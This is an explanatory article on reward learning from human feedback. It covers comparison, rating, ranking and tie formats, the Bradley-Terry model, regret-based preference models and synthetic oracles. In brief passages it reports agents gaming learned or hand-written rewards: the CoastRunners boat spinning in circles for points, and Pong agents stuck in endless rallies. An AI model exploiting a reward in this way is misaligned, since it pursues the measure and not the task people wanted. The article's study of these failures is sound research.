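# Feedback formats for reward learning: pairwise comparisons, ratings, rankings, ties and clip length

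## What is the rater asked, and how does the answer become a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts comes to favour actions that bring more reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that calculates the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people watch recordings of the agent and judge its behaviour, and a second program works out a reward from their answers. The method is best known for its part in training chatbots, but much of the early work used simulated robots and video games. In that work, researchers have asked people different kinds of questions, such as which of two recordings is better or how good a single recording is.

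### A robot that should walk

Walker is a simulated robot with a torso and two legs that should walk to the right. At each small time step, the agent receives the state (here the positions and speeds of the robot's parts) and picks an action (here how hard to turn each joint). The simulator then computes the next state, and the agent gets a reward, for example a positive one if the body moved right and a negative one if it fell over. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour. Many algorithms discount, which means they count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase its expected return. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end point, after which the robot goes back to the start.

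A reward for Walker takes only a few lines of code, since distance and speed cover most of what anyone wants from it. For other tasks, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that success is often hard to define and measure, so programmers reward something that usually accompanies it, and the agent pursues that instead of success. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) gives a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent was supposed to finish the race quickly, but it learned that it could collect more reward by spinning in a circle, on fire, and crashing into other boats.

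Sometimes nobody knows how to write the reward function. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarms of small robots in mind. A designer may know what the whole swarm should achieve without knowing which behaviour of a single robot deserves reward, and she can hardly demonstrate the right behaviour herself. She can still tell a better performance from a worse one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, saw no clear way to write a reward for a backflip by hand, but they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright using 900 comparisons, which someone on the research team made in less than an hour. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that when the judgement is a matter of taste, there may be no true reward function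 to find.

### From clip to reward, and round again

The learning loop that Christiano and colleagues built has become the standard one. With Walker it runs as follows.

The policy, random at first, controls the robot for a while, and the program stores the recordings. It then cuts out clips of one to two seconds and pairs them up. The pairing is not blind. The program keeps three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the labels so far. It draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and sends the rater those on which the three models disagree most. (This turned out to be a mixed blessing. Christiano and colleagues found that it hurt performance on some tasks, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, went back to picking clips at random.)

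The rater watches the two clips and presses one of four keys: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. The written instructions ask the rater to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only what the clip shows. For Walker, they also tell the rater to choose the clip in which the robot's centre moves further to the right or, if the two are roughly level on that, the one in which its centre is higher. So the raters on this task were mostly applying a rule they had been given. That is reasonable for a test meant to check the learned reward against a known one, but it is easier than deciding what good walking looks like.

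Next the program fits the reward model to the labels. The model takes the state and action at one moment and returns a number. Because raters label clips rather than single moments, the program sums the model's numbers over each clip and predicts that the rater will favour the clip with the larger sum. The larger the difference, the more confident the prediction. This is the Bradley-Terry model. The program adjusts the reward model until these predictions match the labels as closely as possible. It counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards pairs marked "can't tell".

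An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, using the model's output as the reward. Comparisons don't determine the zero point or unit of this output, so the program first rescales it to a standard average and spread. As the policy changes, the program cuts new clips from the robot's new behavior. These stages run at the same time, so the robot doesn't wait for the rater.

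On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way with 700 human labels per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The raters saw less than 1% of what the agents did.

In the usual version of some of these tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent can learn that falling matters without a rater's feedback. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the early endings. They also removed the usual penalty for turning the joints too hard, because a rater watching a clip cannot see how much force a joint uses.

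Raters label clips throughout training because the first clips show an untrained robot flailing, and a reward model fitted only to those clips provides little guidance once the robot starts to walk. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the labels at the start, using computer-generated labels, and performance was poor. In the video game Pong, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, so some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same moves.

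The early labels still matter, since a bad reward model can teach the policy useless behavior. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons therefore came from the random policy, and the rest were collected at a rate that fell to half its initial value after two million time steps. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 labels at the start of their longest schedule and spread another 6,300 over training.

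Some studies still fix the clips in advance. In some of the experiments in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) fitted rewards to a fixed set of labelled recordings. This removes other possible explanations for a difference between two methods, such as when each one asks for labels. The recordings came from an agent that had trained on the true reward, so they included more than the aimless movements of an untrained agent. A designer who lacks a reward could not make such a set this way.

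### Four clips and what each format records

The loop can also use feedback other than comparisons. Asking the rater a different question changes what the program stores and how it fits the reward model, but the rest of the loop can stay the same.

Suppose the program has cut four clips of Walker. In clip A the robot takes two clean strides to the right, and its true return is 4. In B it shuffles forward, for a return of 2. C is much the same shuffle, slightly slower, with a return of 1.8. In D the robot topples backwards and ends on −1. The rater sees the clips but not the numbers. A careful rater might answer like this:

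| Format | Clips on screen | Label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A and B | A is better | By how much, and whether either is any good |
| Tie | B and C | Equally good | B's small lead |
| Rating (bad, neutral, good) | One at a time | A good, B neutral, C neutral, D bad | B's small lead, and the distances between classes |
| Ranking | All four | A, B, C, D | The sizes of the gaps |
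| Graded preference | A and D, then B and C | A much better than D, B slightly better than C | What "much" and "slightly" are worth in reward |

If the rater must choose between B and C and picks B, the label looks the same as the one for A against D, although the first gap in return is 0.2 and the second is 5. Allowing a tie avoids this, because a tie is evidence that the two returns are close. "Can't tell" gives no evidence about the returns, and would be the right answer if the robot had slid out of the picture in one of the clips.

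The ranking gives six comparisons (A over B, A over C and so on), but the rater has to keep four clips in mind to produce it. Only the rating records that D is bad in its own right. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a rater comparing two poor clips can at most call them equal, which is also what she would say of two excellent ones. But the rating depends on where the rater draws the line between neutral and good, and another rater may put B on the other side of it.

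The same number of labels can also require very different amounts of watching, because the rater watches one clip for a rating, two for a comparison, and four for this ranking.

### Human raters and synthetic oracles

In many experiments, a short program called a synthetic oracle labels the clips instead of a person. This is possible on benchmark tasks such as Walker, where the true reward exists and the researchers hide it only from the agent. The oracle looks up the true returns and labels the clips immediately. Given B and C, it picks B because B's return is 2 and C's is 1.8. It can also produce ratings: Kharyal and colleagues set thresholds on the return and gave each clip the class it fell into. Thresholds at 0 and 3 would give the four clips the same classes as in the table. A threshold at 1.9 would put B and C in different classes.

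Ibarz and colleagues used an oracle for most of their experiments because it let them run many simulations and compare the learned reward with the real one. An oracle is also a fair way to test how much a learning algorithm can learn from a given kind of label.

Tests with an oracle cannot show which format people find easier. The oracle's answers in every format come from the same four numbers, so comparing B with C is no harder for it than comparing A with D. Ranking forty clips would be no more tiring for it than rating one, and its standard for "good" never changes. Researchers can add errors to its answers, but then they have to decide how many errors each format should get, which is what they would want to learn from people.

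People do answer differently. In a study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight participants rated clips of simulated robots. They chose to use between 4 and 12 rating classes, and often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same return. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as useful as the oracle's to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant. There the human labels were more useful, apparently because the instructions told raters to favour a robot that stood upright, which helped the agent learn. In the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. These figures are rough because each human result comes from a single run.

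Oracle results still have some value. Kharyal and colleagues found only a small difference in final performance between training their method on human ratings and training it on simulated ones. Muslimani and Taylor's method did about equally well with human and simulated teachers on one of two simple balancing tasks. But both findings concern an agent's final performance under one format, so they provide little evidence about how much effort the labels took or how well another format would have worked with the same people.

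There is little evidence from people. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review by Muslimani and Taylor of 45 studies of learning from preferences, published from 2012 to 2024. It found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than themselves. Among the studies with human participants, only 41% included anyone who was not an expert. Even in the best-known human experiments, the researchers supplied the labels themselves for the backflip and two of the eight robot tasks.

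### Where the formats came from

Ratings are the oldest format in the table. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch an agent play Tetris and send a positive or negative signal after a move. The agent learned to predict the signal and chose the move with the highest prediction. It did not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed the trainer had already considered each move's later consequences. By its third game, the agent cleared about 66 lines, while the self-taught programs in the comparison cleared at most five. The best of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, after thousands of games. Knox and Stone also noted that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so a move that earns praise early in training may earn none later.

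A comparison avoids part of that problem, because the rater judges both candidates by the same standard at the same moment. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced learning from preferences in 2011. In one group's paper, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot performed a whole demonstration, and an expert then ranked it among the earlier ones. In their follow-up a year later, the expert only had to say whether the new demonstration was better than the best so far, and a couple of dozen answers were enough to learn a competent policy on two small simulated problems.

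Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced short clips in 2012, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. The expert compared two brief runs from the same starting state. Each run lasted ten time steps in most tasks and 300 in a bicycle simulator, which was a few seconds of riding. Wilson and colleagues believed that experts would find these clips easier to assess than whole solutions. This was a sensible guess, but their experiments couldn't test it because a program gave all the answers.

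Christiano and colleagues adopted the short clips and showed them to paid human raters. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the studies with whole demonstrations, using less than ten times as much human time. They also stopped requiring both clips to start from the same state, which is hard to arrange in a complex simulator, so one clip may start with the robot in mid-stride and the other with it flat on its back. For the Atari games, they therefore told raters to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what it did next.

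## What does a choice between two clips tell the learner?

Almost all work on control tasks uses the Bradley-Terry model to link a rater's choice between two clips to the rewards in them. Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

### From a label to two returns

Write R(A) for the return of clip A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the rater prefers A to B is

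P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

The modelled probability that a person chooses clip A over clip B is the logistic function of A's return minus B's. It equals one half when the returns are equal and approaches 1 as A's return increases relative to B's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

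To fit the reward model to the labels, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss. For one label, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clip the rater chose (a tie counts half for each clip). The total loss is the sum over all labels. With the true returns of the four Walker clips (4, 2, 1.8 and −1), the numbers come out as follows:

| Clips | Difference in return | Chance of choosing the first | Loss if the rater chooses the first | Loss if she chooses the second |
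|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A and D | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.01 |

Suppose the model starts with a predicted return of 0 for both A and B, and the rater chooses A. The model had given that answer a probability P of 0.5. The slope of the loss is −(1 − P) for A's return and +(1 − P) for B's, and gradient descent moves each return against its slope. With a step size of 1, A's return rises to 0.5, B's falls to −0.5, and the predicted probability of choosing A rises to 0.73. A second identical label moves each return by only 0.27, and a third by 0.18. The returns move more when the model gave the rater's answer a lower probability. If the predicted returns were 4 for A and 2 for B and the rater chose B, A's return would fall by 0.88 and B's would rise by the same amount.

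In practice the program adjusts the weights of a neural network, so a label on A and B also shifts the predictions for clips that resemble them. Because the return is a plain sum, the label pushes equally on the predicted reward for every moment in a clip. If A contains two good strides and a stumble, choosing A pushes up the reward for the stumble too, and only other comparisons can correct that.

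### What one comparison leaves out

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. Usually it carries less. If the model already gives A a 99% chance against D, the answer carries about 0.08 bits on average. Nobody can predict the answer for B against C, so it carries more information by this measure, but most of the unpredictability comes from the rater's wavering and has nothing to do with the reward.

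A rater choosing between two clips has no way to report that both are bad. Returns of 4 and 2 give a probability of 0.88 that the rater picks the clip with the higher return, and so do returns of −96 and −98, because the probability depends only on the difference. Adding a constant c to the reward at every time step raises the return of an n-step clip by c × n. If both clips have n steps, the difference between their returns doesn't change, so more labels of the same kind don't help the learner determine c.

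The missing constant does no harm when all episodes last equally long, because it adds the same amount to each, but it can do great harm when the agent's behaviour affects episode length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a small grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the goal is five steps away and an episode can last 100 steps, going straight there earns −5 and wandering until the end earns −100. Adding 2 to every reward changes these totals to +5 and +100, so the best policy now avoids the goal, even though a comparison of two five-step clips has the same probability under both rewards. In the paper's experiments on such tasks, the standard method performed very badly until Knox and colleagues added a workaround.

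Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing early endings with a penalty, although they made that change for another reason. Knox and colleagues suspect that the missing constant is part of the reason researchers commonly fix the episode length.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons between clips of every length determine the reward of every possible move exactly. But these comparisons include single moves against empty clips, and it is hard to imagine a rater deciding whether one step of walking is better than no clip at all.

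### Why mistakes reveal the size of a preference

One label doesn't show how much better A is than B, but many labels can, as long as raters are sometimes inconsistent. If raters choose A over B in 88 cases out of 100, the program can invert the logistic function to get a difference in return of ln(88/12), or about 2. If they choose B over C in 55 cases out of 100, the difference is about 0.2.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), which trains the policy without a reward model, does this. It collects 50 answers per pair from a simulated rater and converts the share into a difference in return. A person shown the same pair 50 times would presumably remember her first answer. The usual method rarely repeats a pair and relies on the network to pool the answers to similar ones, but the principle is the same. Once the predicted difference between A and B reaches 2, the 88 small pushes from raters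 who choose A (0.12 each) cancel the 12 large pushes from those who choose B (0.88 each), and the difference stops changing. If everyone always chose A, there would be no opposing pushes, and the difference would keep growing until something else in the training stopped it.

Big differences are hard to measure this way. Under the model, D has less than a 1% chance of beating A, so in about seven out of ten sets of 50 answers, D would never win and the calculation would return an infinite difference. Comparing both clips with B works better. A beats B 88% of the time and B beats D 95% of the time, which gives differences of 2 and 3 that add up to the correct total of 5.

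A rater who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the clips. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe action, which earns 0, and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases a perfect rater prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so her labels are the same and the learner can't tell which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues found more generally that noisy comparisons leave less doubt about the reward than perfect ones.

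This result holds only with unlimited data and errors that follow the logistic curve exactly, as Skalse and colleagues stress. In the gamble, a Bradley-Terry rater would wrongly prefer playing safe to winning about 17 times in a million if the prize were 11 and about 123 times in a million if it were 9, a difference no experiment with people will detect. The size of the inferred reward differences also depends on the rater, since a more attentive rater makes fewer mistakes, which makes the differences look larger.

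The synthetic oracle of Christiano and colleagues never makes mistakes either, yet agents learned well from it. Part of the explanation may be that ranking many clips by total reward limits what the rewards within them can be. If the oracle prefers a clip with three strides and a stumble to a clip of standing still, then the stumble subtracts less reward than the three strides add. Skalse and colleagues proved that in some tasks the order of all clips determines everything about the reward except its unit, while in others it leaves the sizes of the rewards almost entirely undetermined.

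### Allowing for plain errors

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with close calls, such as pressing the wrong key. The Bradley-Terry model hardly allows for these when one clip is much better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because they expected people to make some errors however large the difference. The predicted probability becomes

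0.9 × P(A over B) + 0.05

Half of all random answers are right by luck, so assuming that 10% of answers are random allows for a 5% rate of wrong answers even between the best clip and the worst. This changes the predictions only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.84 for A over B and from 0.99 to 0.94 for A over D. It has a larger effect on learning. If a rater accidentally chooses D over A, the plain model moves each clip's return by 0.99 in the wrong direction, while the model with the allowance moves it by only 0.11. Christiano and colleagues tested several parts of their method by removing them one at a time, but not the allowance for random answers, so its contribution is unknown.

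### Do people judge the outcome or the decision?

So far, a clip's score has been the sum of the rewards inside it, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They doubt that people judge clips this way. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out in serious danger, swerves, and escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it leaves out the crash, but most people would surely prefer the second.

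Their alternative is that people judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let V be the value of a state, meaning the return that an optimal policy would collect from there on. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

With some invented numbers, where a scrape costs 5 and a crash costs 100, the two clips look like this:

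| Clip | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The regret model uses the same logistic function but replaces returns with regrets, so the clip with less regret is more likely to be chosen. The partial-return model gives the clip of the car heading for the wall a 99% chance of being chosen, while the regret model gives the clip of the escape a chance of almost 100%. The same problem arises in Walker, where a clip that ends with the robot tipping over may contain as much forward movement as a clip of steady walking.

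A good decision can turn out badly when luck plays a part, so Knox and colleagues define regret more generally. At each step of the clip, they subtract the expected return of the action taken from that of the best action, and they add up these differences. Buying a lottery ticket, which loses money on average, therefore adds to regret even if the ticket wins.

They then asked whether unlimited labels on every possible pair of clips would lead the learner to a reward with the right optimal policies. If so, the model of preference is identifiable. They proved that the regret model is identifiable, with or without noise. A clip's regret is zero if all its actions are optimal and positive otherwise. Clips with zero regret are therefore preferred to all others, and their actions show what is optimal in every state. In the gamble, winning and losing follow from the same decision, so they have the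 same regret, and both are preferred to playing safe exactly when the prize is above 10. The partial-return model is not identifiable in the gamble or in tasks with episodes of varying length. It is also not identifiable with one-step clips if the learner must work out how heavily to discount later rewards, because such clips contain no later rewards.

The proof assumes, though, that the rater can recognise an optimal action. In effect, she has already solved the task and passes on the solution through her labels. That is plausible for a car and a wall, but much less so for a robot with dozens of joints.

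Knox and colleagues also tested the two models on people, using a simple delivery game. A van drives around a 10-by-10 grid, earns 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks add or subtract a point or two. Participants recruited online learned the rules with dollar amounts in place of points, played the game themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 participants.

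On labels held back from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for a coin toss. A loss of 0.57 roughly means giving the rater's actual answer a 57% chance, and 0.62 means 54%, so regret described people's choices better, but neither model described them well. Some answers were "same", which neither model can predict better than a coin toss. More convincing evidence for regret comes from a second analysis, which found that among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

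The regret model also needed fewer of these people's labels to learn a good reward. Both models led to near-optimal driving with around 180 labels or more, but the regret model did so more often with 90 or fewer. Knox and colleagues had even collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without them. However, the regret method needs an estimate of the optimal values each time the reward changes. The van's world is small enough to calculate these values, but estimating them for a complex robot would be much harder.

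### Why the usual assumption still works

If people judge by regret, why did the method of Christiano and colleagues succeed when it assumes partial return? *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. The method fits a number to each time step so that the sum over a clip predicts the rater's choices. Regret is also a sum over time steps, so the method learns each step's regret, with its sign reversed, instead of the reward. This quantity is called the advantage, and it is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other.

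An agent that treats the advantage as its reward learns the optimal policy, because the most it can collect at each step is 0, which it gets by acting optimally. It should also learn faster than it would from the true reward, because each action's advantage already reflects its later consequences. In simulated grid tasks, agents did learn faster this way.

The missing constant is again the weak point, because training on equal-length clips can leave the learned numbers slightly too high or too low overall. If the numbers around any loop add up to more than zero, the agent will circle forever, and if every loop adds up to less than zero, it will hurry to end the episode. Knox and colleagues considerably reduced this bias, but did not remove it, by including clips that run past the end of an episode, where the agent stays in a final state that earns nothing. All the labels in these experiments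 came from simulated raters who judged by regret, so the results offer a possible explanation for why the usual method succeeded with people but don't prove it.

### What raters expect to happen next

Other researchers accept that raters look beyond the end of the clip but doubt that raters know the optimal policy. Assmus and colleagues assume that the rater adds up the rewards in the clip and then guesses how the agent she is watching would carry on. She would prefer a robot moving towards a goal to one moving away from it, even if their average distance from the goal were the same. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, let the expected future depend on the rater's own beliefs, right or wrong, and show that a learner can still work out her goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model, which applies the logistic function to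 the sum of the rewards in the clip and the value of its last state.

Regret and partial return give the same probabilities for whole episodes that start in the same state, provided chance plays no part, because nothing follows the end of an episode. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has simulated raters compare whole episodes, on the grounds that adding up the rewards in short clips gives labels that don't match human judgement. That objection applies to most synthetic oracles for short clips, including the one Christiano and colleagues used. However, comparing whole episodes makes it harder for the learner to work out which moments earned the label.

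### Can raters learn to fit the model?

Researchers could try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in three ways with the delivery game.

The simplest intervention was to show people either the partial return or the regret of each clip next to it. About 40 people took part in each condition, and both groups' choices moved clearly towards the preference model whose numbers they saw. This shows only that people can be influenced. The method can't be used to learn an unknown reward, because calculating these numbers requires knowing the reward already.

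A more practical approach was to teach people to calculate either partial return or regret and then hide the numbers. With ten people per group, training again moved both groups in the intended direction. But the program learned a worse reward from the group trained on partial return than from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return. When participants moved to a different game, with a spaceship, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, since untrained people already fitted the regret model better than people trained on partial return fitted the partial return model.

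The easiest change was to reword the question. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect on the fit to regret. Each group had only nine people. In a version of the game with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people weigh the van's expected prospects, including luck, but it moved their answers significantly towards regret.

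Even so, the instructions are worth wording carefully. Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only what the clip shows. This resembles the question about immediate outcomes, and may have brought raters closer to the model assumed in the program.

### When no score fits

Every model in this section gives each clip a single score and predicts choices from the difference between two scores. Real choices may not fit any set of scores. For example, no three scores can reproduce the choices of raters who prefer clip A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70 to 30. Raters might choose this way if they look at speed in one pair and posture in another.

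In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that in such cases training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often raters compare it. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the clips get equal scores and every prediction is 50%. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the prediction for A over B is 67%, close to the truth, but the prediction for B over C is 41%, even though raters usually prefer B. The rule for choosing pairs, such as picking those on which several reward models disagree, can therefore change the learned reward.

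More labels don't fix the errors in predicted probabilities that come from a wrong choice model. Pukdee and colleagues trained on up to 131,072 comparisons of artificial items, not clips of behaviour. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was correct, but was still 6.6 points when it was wrong. The learned scores were about equally close to the best available ones in both cases.

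They also found that learning goes badly when the comparisons do not link the items well. Suppose raters compared A only with B, both clips of walking, and C only with D, both clips of falling over. The learner could add any constant to the scores of A and B without contradicting a label. A network might fill the gap from what the clips have in common, but otherwise it could not learn from these labels that walking is better than falling over.

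## What should be done when two clips look equally good?

Christiano and colleagues asked raters, in one task, to judge how well a pendulum stayed upright. The instructions told them to expect many ties, when the pendulum has fallen in both clips, and many "can't tell" answers, when it is off the side of the screen. A tie means the rater judged the clips equally good or equally bad, while "can't tell" means the rater couldn't compare them.

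*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of test tasks with simulated raters, also lets raters skip a pair. A simulated rater skips when neither clip shows the desired behaviour. The paper calls such pairs "incomparable", though it is often easy to see which of two bad clips is worse. Christiano's raters would mark two clips of fallen pendulums as a tie, while a simulated rater in *B-Pref* could skip them.

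The reward model learns from ties, but pairs that get either of the other two answers are discarded. Discarding a pair that the rater couldn't see properly does little harm, but discarding every pair of bad clips could do a lot, because early in training nearly all clips are bad and the agent still has to learn which failures are less severe. Christiano and colleagues tried to keep discards rare by asking raters of Atari games to press "can't tell" only if they were truly confused, and to treat a clip that starts after the agent has died as average play.

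### Half a vote for each clip

Since a tie counts as half a vote for each clip, its loss is the average of the losses for the two possible choices. For B and C, whose predicted returns are 2 and 1.8, that is (0.598 + 0.798) / 2 = 0.698. This is close to the lowest possible loss for a tie, 0.693, which the model reaches when it predicts equal returns. The label therefore changes the returns only slightly. With a step size of 1, B's return falls by 0.05 and C's rises by 0.05.

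A tie between A and D, whose returns are 4 and −1, gives a loss of about 2.5. One step on this loss lowers A's return by 0.49 and raises D's by the same amount. No tie can move a return by more than 0.5 in one step. If the rater pressed "tie" by accident, the mistake moves the returns about half as far as choosing D would have.

Counting a tie as half a vote for each clip is a workaround, because the Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes and gives ties no probability. The program can't learn how close two clips must be before a rater calls them equal. It also treats a choice of B over C the same whether or not the rater had a tie button, although the choice is stronger evidence that B is better if the rater could have pressed "tie".

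### Giving ties their own probability

Statisticians solved this problem decades ago, in two different ways. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), a paper on training language models, sets the two solutions side by side. Write d for the return of clip A minus the return of clip B. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ − d))

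P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ + d))

P(tie) = (exp(2θ) − 1) × P(A over B) × P(B over A)

The rater forms a noisy impression of how much the clips differ in quality and picks the one that seems better only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, θ. Otherwise she presses "tie".

Davidson's model of 1970 uses

P(A over B) = exp(d/2) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

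Here ν sets how readily the rater calls a tie. Davidson wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two choice probabilities, which is the square root of their product. His model also assumes that adding a tie button doesn't change the odds between the clips. If a rater would choose A seven times as often as B without the button, she still does so with it when she doesn't call a tie. Setting θ or ν to 0 removes ties and reduces either model to Bradley-Terry.

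The table uses θ = 1 and ν = 1.72, which give two identical clips a 46% chance of a tie in both models.

| Clips | Difference in return | Rao-Kupper: better clip | Rao-Kupper: tie | Davidson: better clip | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.2 | 31% | 46% | 30% | 46% |
| A and B | 2 | 73% | 22% | 57% | 36% |
| A and D | 5 | 98% | 2% | 87% | 12% |

The two models predict similar tie rates for close pairs, but Davidson's predicts far more ties between clips that differ a lot. A tie between A and D is therefore less likely under Rao-Kupper, so it moves each return by 0.98, compared with 0.43 under Davidson. Both models also make larger updates than Bradley-Terry when the rater picks a clip. If the rater chooses A over B, each return moves by 0.27 under Rao-Kupper and 0.26 under Davidson, compared with 0.12 under Bradley-Terry.

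### Forcing a choice, or dropping the pair

Many experiments have no tie button, or remove the ties before training. The two models make it possible to work out what this does to the learned reward. Suppose a great many raters judge each pair, and the program fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to their answers. If raters without a tie button settle their ties by tossing a coin, half the ties go to each clip, so on average forced choices have the same effect as half votes. The program would then infer these differences in return:

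| True difference | Rao-Kupper raters, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper raters, half votes or forced choices | Davidson raters, ties dropped | Davidson raters, half votes or forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 5.98 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.63 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the estimated reward differences between clips if raters call a tie whenever the difference seems smaller than some threshold, but it doesn't distort them if raters follow Davidson's model. Counting a tie as half a vote for each clip makes the estimated differences too small in both cases. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), a paper on language models, describes this kind of error as a bias in the measured strength of preference.

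For a control task, the bias matters less than it appears to from the table, because the program rescales the reward and only the relative sizes matter. The largest true difference in the table is 25 times the smallest, and the inferred ratio is between 20 and 29 in every column. With plenty of labels, the treatment of ties should therefore have only a modest effect on the reward.

With few labels, forced choices add noise. If the model already predicts equal returns for B and C, a tie leaves those predictions unchanged, while a forced choice moves each by 0.5 in a random direction. Forced choices can also add bias, because raters might not choose at random. A rater who always presses the left key when she can't decide adds only noise, provided the program shuffles the sides. But if she picks the robot with the livelier arm movements whenever a pair is close, the model will learn to reward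 arm movements.

Dropping close pairs has a different drawback, since it removes the direct evidence that B and C are worth about the same. The network can then learn this only from how each of them fared against other clips. Dropping close pairs also discards the differences that take the fewest answers to measure precisely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, measuring the gap between A and D to a given precision takes about 37 times as many answers as measuring the gap between B and C.

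Researchers who use a synthetic oracle can also filter out close pairs. This removes the pairs on which people would make most of their mistakes, so a method tested this way may look better than it would with human raters.

### Do tie labels help the agent?

In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the oracle often labeled a pair a tie because neither clip scored any points. They report in a footnote that such ties never made up a large majority of the labels, and that ties give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. This condition makes sense because a reward model that gives every moment the same reward fits every tie between equally long clips perfectly, so it can learn what earns points only from pairs in which one clip was preferred. The researchers did not test whether ties help by training without them.

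Lee and colleagues come closer to a test by training agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, using oracles that differ in one respect at a time. The basic oracle always chooses the clip with the higher return. The Equal oracle calls a tie if the returns differ by less than a threshold, and the Skip oracle discards the pair if both returns are below it. The threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average return over a stretch as long as the clip, so it rises as the agent improves. If the policy averages 3 per clip, the threshold is 0.3. The Equal oracle then calls B and C a tie, while the Skip oracle discards only pairs in which both returns are below 0.3.

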